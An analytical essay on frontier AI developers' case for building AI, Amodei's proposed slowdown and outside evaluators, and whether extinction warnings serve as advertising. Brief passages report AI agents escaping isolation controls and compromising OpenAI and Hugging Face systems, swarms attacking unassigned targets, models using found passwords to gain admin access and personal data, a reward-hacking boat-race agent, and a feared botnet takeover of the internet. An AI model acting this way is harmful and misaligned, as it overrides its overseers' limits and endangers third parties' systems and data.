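Amodei (2026) uses the same reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

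Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark supplies a counterexample in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, when both men worked at OpenAI, a program learning to play a boat-racing video game scored more by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, than it would have by finishing the race. Clark still uses that example to explain why he is afraid of today's systems. If researchers could learn something lasting about misaligned goals from such a weak program, the research of 2023 wasn't hopeless either. Amodei's point still holds for deception, because the boat-racing program wasn't capable of it and researchers need a model that is in order to study it.

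A more serious problem with the 2023 argument for building is that it supports access to powerful models, not a race to build them. Governments could require companies to open their models to outside researchers. And if today's models really do offer almost endless material for research, safety researchers have plenty to do before anybody trains the next one. By 2026, Amodei accepted part of this. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, which is a reason to build more slowly.

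Anthropic could reply that each generation of models brings new abilities, and so new failures, and that researchers who stop at this generation will be unprepared for whatever a less careful company builds next. That is reasonable, but it makes the research argument depend again on the claim that somebody else will build the next generation anyway.

OpenAI has put more weight on learning from how its systems are used. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for releasing successively more powerful systems so that the company and society could find problems and adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. He also wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection: isolated environments during research,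 alignment tests and monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

When developers learn by experience, their mistakes can harm other people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that in the Hugging Face incident its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did learn from this, and it now cites the incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. But the approach works only as long as the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and nobody could recover from extinction.

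### Delay costs lives

Amodei draws on personal experience when he argues for AI's medical benefits. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In his September essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who believes that has to consider the deaths that would result from delaying those cures.

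How many lives would be lost by delaying AI depends on how much a lack of intelligence is holding medicine back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expected AI to speed biology up about tenfold but not a thousandfold, because experiments on living things take time, data are scarce and clinical trials are slow. In June 2026 he proposed reforms to help agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Governments could make changes like that without a more capable model. To the extent that trials and approvals are the bottleneck, delaying AI by a few months would delay new treatments by less than that, and so cause fewer deaths than if treatments were delayed just as long.

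The larger objection is that AI could kill far more people than a delay would. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. With a little over eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

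If extinction makes up even a small part of Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would remove a modest share of that risk, then waiting a year should save more lives than it loses. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would conclude that waiting loses more lives. The argument for building AI sooner to save lives is therefore strongest for people who think AI is fairly safe, and the developers who use it have publicly said they don't think that.

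To justify building AI now, developers have to argue that delay would not add much safety, either because researchers would waste the time or because someone less careful would use it to catch up. Amodei has argued that researchers would have wasted a delay in 2023, but he no longer makes that argument about the present. He still makes the second argument, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

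### People need to hear both sides

Unlike the other arguments, this one defends what developers say about AI more than their decision to build it. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions that slow need early notice of what is coming. According to The Decoder, Amodei rejects the idea that the AI industry merely has a public relations problem, and holds that the public's concern is justified and that openness about real risks is part of democratic accountability. He also wants people to know about the benefits, partly so that they understand what they would be giving up.

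Clark says he is optimistic about how far the technology will go and also deeply afraid of it. He urges the public to force companies like his to publish what they know. He argues that people worried about jobs should demand economic data, and that people worried about misaligned systems should demand details about those systems.

Critics answer that a company with something to sell is a poor source on either the dangers or the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, which Amodei asserts more than he argues for. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Neither complaint shows that the warnings or the promises are false, and whether they are sincere is a separate question. But listeners can't easily tell which facts a company has left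 out.

The developers' best reply to their critics is that nobody else has the facts early enough to warn the public. If the laboratories kept quiet, voters would learn of a danger only once it had reached them. Clark's demand for compulsory disclosure answers the critics better than Amodei's essays do, because the public wouldn't have to trust the company to choose what to reveal. In making that demand, Clark also concedes that voluntary disclosure isn't enough.

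### A proposal to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace might be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei said geopolitical rivals made coordination difficult. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between people like himself and Hassabis, who could work something out. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

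Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. Puel points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026) that in January Amodei had considered slowing down fundamentally impossible.

He said two things had changed his mind. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of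 billions of dollars in damage.

Both are reasons to think AI is more dangerous than it seemed in January, but neither makes it easier to get China to slow down, which had been his main objection. He therefore asks for less than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He hopes this can be done without giving up America's lead or the companies' commercial advantage, so the length of America's lead limits how much of a slowdown he can propose.

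The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
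3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The second would need government help because some forms of the agreement are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Competition law generally discourages market leaders from agreeing to hold back their products.

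Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* reports that Musk, whose companies sell Anthropic a great deal of data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* reports that Hassabis also agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026). AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Hassabis the more cautious endorser, and called the whole slowdown "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his commentary (Goertzel, 2026).

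Altman's promise is the best single piece of evidence for the race to the top, because a rival publicly matched one of Anthropic's safety measures on the day Anthropic announced it. The endorsements of slowing down are weaker evidence because they didn't commit anyone to a particular speed.

### What the critics said

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. President Trump also rejected the plan, saying it would give China an advantage and calling the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

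Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says, but describes the plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way. He is most persuasive on the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn as much, the money comes from people who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

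He overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's head of public policy asked for a national law with the power to block unsafe models. In November Amodei added that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI legislation. But no such law was in force when the evaluators arrived, so they worked at Anthropic with its permission.

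Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. A defender could say that a careful company needs capital to stay near the front. That defence again depends on *q* and *s*, because the same money also speeds up the race.

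Other critics thought the plan too weak for the danger it described. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) doubted that the measures would deal with a swarm that could seize the internet. He also reported Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

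### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was meant mainly to give the company time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with.

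He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and it may be for Anthropic's commercial position. The benefit to everyone else looks smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in his group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues during the delay.

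The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model because it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. If it stayed in place throughout AI's rapid self-improvement, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

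Lifland supports the waiting periods and would make them longer. He mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he has suggested that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

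## Do the warnings work as advertising?

Eleven days before Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic listed its shares with a prospectus that named existential risk to humanity. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully. The sale raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Critics who call the warnings advertising would expect a sale like this, but so would anyone who thinks that investors looked at the revenue and skipped the warnings.

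### How danger could sell a product

The argument has three steps:

1. A technology that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers pay for powerful technology, and investors pay for a share in it.
3. A company that persuades people its technology is dangerous therefore also persuades them that it is valuable.

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. If AI can wipe out civilisation, writes Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Coxon had insisted that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a fear can be real and still be good marketing.

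Danger doesn't always imply useful power. Asbestos is dangerous, and a nuclear weapon could help to end civilisation, but neither can do office work. The inference from danger to usefulness is stronger for AI, because developers say the danger comes from general competence, which is also what they sell. Even so, a model could be good enough at finding software flaws to alarm a government and still be poor at helping an accountant.

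The link between power and value is weaker still, because a buyer may not want a powerful product that its maker can't control. An investor might see a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough to earn large profits. A warning raises that chance to 60%, but it also makes the investor expect lawsuits, regulation or accidents to take 10% of those profits. The investment is now worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the full profits, up from 50%. If the investor instead expects to lose 20% of the profits, the figure is 48%, so the warning has made the investment less attractive. For an investor who was already 95% sure of AI's power, an expected loss of more than 5% lowers the investment's value even if the warning removes all remaining doubt.

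If investors think roughly this way, warnings should work best as advertising to people who doubt that AI is powerful. There were many more of those doubters in 2019 than among the buyers of Anthropic's shares in 2026.

### Who makes the charge

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts a technology company's inflated claims and then deplores the consequences. One example, from a Vice podcast about the essay, is the fear that an artificial general intelligence will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics, who lend a company credibility by treating its sales claims as fact. A company that issues the warning itself gets no such independent endorsement, so his idea applies less well to Amodei than to a worried professor who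 has no product to sell.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar idea to the industry in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They place people who promise that AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world in the same movement, because both groups assume AI will become powerful. In remarks to the BBC that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Her argument depends on the claims being unsubstantiated, but Serazio's could hold even if they were true, because true claims can also serve as advertising.

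In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that the warnings are a pitch to investors. In his view, insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* likewise discusses the warnings alongside the companies' record fundraising. It cites a prediction by Jack Clark of Anthropic that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself unaided. The forecast is alarming, but it would also strongly appeal to investors in Anthropic.

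Another version of the advertising argument concerns customers who fear for their own businesses. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks it has worked brilliantly, unfortunately for the industries that look most vulnerable to disruption. A manager who hears that AI will destroy the firm's line of work may buy AI to avoid falling behind. The manager need not believe in extinction, and this is probably the easiest version to believe, because buying the product lets the manager escape the danger, which would not be true of extinction.

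The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the tactic to the 1970s, when people in the computer industry used "fear, uncertainty and doubt" to describe scaring customers away from a competitor's machines. Anthropic's warnings about less careful rivals resemble this more than its warnings about AI in general do, because a general warning advertises every developer's product.

Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He competes with Anthropic for customers, so he had a reason to belittle its warnings, and his own company had given similar warnings first, seven years earlier. According to TechFeed's summary of Thomas Germain's BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably bring about the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

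Some of the best evidence against the charge comes from Serazio's own research. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If a company believed that doom sold subscriptions, it would presumably put some in its commercials. Serazio could answer that the commercials are aimed at consumers and the doom at investors, who have to believe that AI will do much more than these everyday tasks. The claim would then need to be tested mainly on investors.

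### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many headlines left out this uncertainty and called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

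OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August, two graduate students at Brown University also published a reproduction of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its research partners had found that readers thought the model's text was convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output.

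OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2, as Altman has since conceded, but the kind of danger it warned about was real. People have used GPT-2's successors to write spam and phishing messages. The nine-month delay in releasing the full model also gave researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no commercial product to promote and would not launch one until the following year, but it did need capital. It set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. This timing fits the critics' claim that the warning was advertising, and few people then believed that a program for predicting words could be dangerous, so OpenAI had many sceptics to impress. But an investor with Microsoft's expertise could ask to examine the technology instead of relying on headlines. OpenAI also lost no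 sales by withholding GPT-2, so the decision is weak evidence that the company meant what it said.

### Claude Mythos and the chosen few

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". TechFeed reports that the company said Mythos was far better than human experts at finding security flaws in software, and that the consequences for the economy, public safety and national security could be severe. Germain observed in his BBC article that McDonald's never announces a burger so delicious that it would be unethical to serve it. But unlike a burger, a model like Mythos might give someone the means to rob a bank.

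Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws, under a programme called Glasswing. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It also predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies might have models of the same class and might release them without similar safeguards. The six-month mark has only just arrived.

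Giving defenders a head start makes sense for security. The arrangement was also very good publicity, since it made Mythos exclusive and gave Anthropic a reason to talk to power grid operators. Either purpose would have led to much the same programme, so its existence can't show which mattered more to Anthropic.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had paying customers and probably gave up some sales by keeping its newest model from the public. It may not have given up many, since Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a company short of computing power loses less by withholding a model.

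Bender's complaint that such claims are unsubstantiated was fair in April, when outsiders could not check them, but it is now harder to sustain for cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. These incidents do not directly test Anthropic's April claims about Mythos, but they make it implausible that the company was bluffing about the general danger.

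Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a firm with an interest in the market for private shares. Anthropic announced Mythos between the two valuations, in April, and Fortune (2026) described the demand for shares in the May round as "relentless". This timing is consistent with the view that fear sells.

Anthropic's revenue rose almost as fast as its valuation, by about 2.4 times compared with 2.5. Figures from the company's filings, reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. If investors had paid the same price for each dollar of revenue as before, they would have reached nearly the same valuation without hearing of Mythos. The announcement could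 still have helped indirectly, by bringing in customers for Anthropic's other models or persuading investors that the growth would last, but revenue growth leaves no large jump in the valuation unexplained.

### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are risk factors, the part of a US securities filing that must tell investors what could harm the business. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. She calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings.

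Length is a poor measure of alarm. Meta filed in 2012, when it was still called Facebook, and Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words though nobody expects its products to cause a catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary risks, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, or local opposition to data centres. A company with a novel ownership structure, a lawsuit against the Pentagon and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments would have a long list of risks even if AI were harmless.

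The law also gives companies a reason to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. The company generally can't defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest. Specific warnings can also help it in court if its forecasts turn out badly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages generic risks and requires a short summary when the section runs past 15 pages, but writing a summary is a small burden. Lawyers therefore have reason to include even remote dangers, because leaving out one that comes true may cost the client a fortune.

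Leaving out extinction would have been particularly rash for Anthropic, because its chief executive and staff had discussed it in public and an aggrieved shareholder could have quoted them. The company also had to avoid describing something that had already happened as merely possible. That is probably why it said its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A careful lawyer would have insisted on most of these disclosures, so they are little evidence of whether Anthropic thinks danger attracts investors.

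Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the filing to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and says that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It gives no probability and doesn't name anyone who holds the concern. Seven weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had written in his reply to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reports. He had also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

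Mills is right that the prospectus is extreme by Wall Street's standards, and Mowshowitz is also right that it is milder than what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. His comparison is the better test of the claim that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic used milder language about extinction with investors than its researcher had used online. Lawyers may have chosen that wording, but the company evidently did not expect to sell more shares by frightening people.

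Anthropic did expect benefits to sell shares. In the opening pages, it writes that AI, if people manage it well, could bring cures for major diseases within reach and transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The founders give both the promise and the warning in their letter, writing that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay thinks AI's enormous risk and potential are, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", since it courts business customers by stressing safety. But a company that sells safety is asking customers to trust it, which is different from impressing them with how dangerous its product is.

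In one part of the prospectus, though, danger and value are very hard to separate. Mowshowitz identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. In September, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason to slow down. According to Rijo, on 2 November Anthropic added to the risk factors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That disclosure could alarm readers worried about safety and encourage those who hope Anthropic will pull ahead of its competitors. It is the filing's best support for the critics' claim that danger implies power. Even so, investors who wanted faster progress would have welcomed the news without a warning.

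Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everybody else, and he wants a second prospectus for the public. The law also explains this omission, because a securities filing covers harm to the public only where that harm could cost shareholders money. One of Anthropic's warnings, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, is that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a shortfall that would be fairly minor compared with the incident's other consequences.

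*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the SEC. The share mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many of the passages about AI risk were generic. Most of these companies do not sell AI, so they had no reason to advertise its power. They were following their lawyers' advice and other companies' example. This is a good reason not to assume that a warning in a securities filing is a sales pitch.

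### What share prices can tell

Amodei published his call to slow down on a Saturday, so investors could not trade on it until Monday, 14 September. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell more than 3% that morning. Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5% to 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. By the close, the S&P 500 was down 0.48% and the technology sector 1.67%, but communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

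Chipmakers lost the most. If investors had simply heard that AI was more powerful than they thought, chipmakers should have gained, because demand for chips would rise. Alphabet's rise fits the advertising reading better, since it owns Google DeepMind, but the analyst Gil Luria gave Roytburg a different explanation. If progress slows, he said, large technology companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on what they already own, while the firms that supply the data centres lose orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up. Both men were discussing the proposal to slow down, and neither explanation depends on danger making AI more valuable.

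In any case, that day is a poor test of how a warning affects share prices. Oil prices were climbing, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. More importantly, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had led the call, had not listed their shares, so neither company had a market price. To isolate the effect of a warning, a researcher would need one from a listed company, issued without a proposal to spend less and on a day with little other market news.

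Bankers seem to have thought the warnings would hurt share sales. In June, The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reported that the companies' bankers wanted them to tone down the fear before selling shares. In September, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's resignation as trouble for Anthropic's offering, and Anthropic replied that it had always been open about both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The first report is weak evidence, but bankers have good reason to want a high share price, and they would be unlikely to ask for less fear if it raised the price.

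Warnings may also help the companies' opponents. Brian Merchant, a journalist and critic of the industry, does not believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he suggests in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the idea may strengthen the movement against AI companies. If so, the warnings recruit opponents of the product even if they also advertise it.

The warnings did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. We can't tell whether the warnings helped, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction. Revenue growth is again a simpler explanation for the price. The valuation rose by about 55% from the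 May funding round to the offering, and revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments could avoid this problem, since a researcher can show a warning to one group and not to another. Nobody appears to have tested the full chain, in which a warning about AI leads people to believe in its power and that belief leads to a purchase or a higher valuation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have shown people alarming headlines about AI, but they measured which harms worried participants, not what participants would pay. Other researchers have tested parts of the chain, mostly with products much more ordinary than Mythos.

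Claims of superior performance seem to sell AI less well than the critics' argument requires. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment from either a doctor or a computer, and described the two as about equally accurate in the past. About 40% signed up for the doctor, but only about a quarter for the computer. In further experiments, people gave less weight to differences in accuracy when the provider was automated, so telling them that a machine outperformed a human swayed them less than it should have. The participants worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. A stress test is personal, and a company buying software to check its code might well respond differently.

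Even the term "artificial intelligence" can put customers off. *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2024) found that people were less willing to buy a product or service when its description included the term, apparently because it lowered their emotional trust in the product. The effect was stronger for purchases that people considered risky, which fits poorly with the theory that danger attracts customers.

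Results that favour the critics point to awe as a source of AI's appeal. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were typically keener to use it. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. Greater confidence in its abilities or less fear of it did not explain their keenness. Warnings that AI might end the world could plausibly produce awe too, although these experiments did not test that. If so, the warnings might sell AI without changing anyone's estimate of its power, which is not quite the mechanism that Serazio and Seymour describe.

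Research on other products shows that a warning can sometimes make a product more appealing. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (Bushman and Stack, 1996) found that warning labels made violent television programmes more attractive, and withholding GPT-2 or Mythos may have had a similar effect. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) found that warnings about a product such as cigarettes could increase its appeal when people expected to use it in the distant future or had seen the advertisement some time before. The paper's explanation is that people think less about the side effects as the distance in time grows, but still see the seller as honest. Extinction is a distant danger for most listeners, so the result may carry over to AI. If it does, the warning helps sell the product by making the company look honest rather than by making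 the product look powerful.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show investors the same description of an AI company with a warning of extinction, a warning that the product is unreliable, or no warning, then ask how powerful the technology seems and how much they would invest. If Serazio and Seymour are right, the group that read about extinction should rate the technology as more powerful and offer more money for that reason. The investors would need real money at stake, because they could exaggerate a hypothetical investment without losing anything.

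## How have policymakers responded, and has it favoured the companies?

Lawmakers hear the warnings too, often from companies that are asking them for regulation. Critics suspect these companies of seeking regulatory capture, by pushing for rules that they can afford and their competitors can't. The standard form of this idea comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A licensing rule, for example, can protect existing licence holders from unlicensed competitors.

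### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in a 1983 article how such rules win support. Parts of the United States banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because competing bars and shops had to close. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians who kept it.

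The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI needs strict rules to prevent disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually got what they wanted. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He said that independent researchers such as Hinton and Bengio were supplying the lobbyists with arguments. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

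In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to 404 Media, he also complained that the company was trying to bring in AI regulation "through Blue states like California".

All four men had interests of their own. Andreessen's and Ng's firms invest in AI start-ups, Meta gave away the weights of its models, and Sacks was a venture capitalist. Yandle's model therefore also fits the opponents of regulation, who include sincere believers in open software and free enquiry as well as investors who profit when governments leave AI alone. *Views on AI aren't binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), lists the field's basic disagreements, including whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk.

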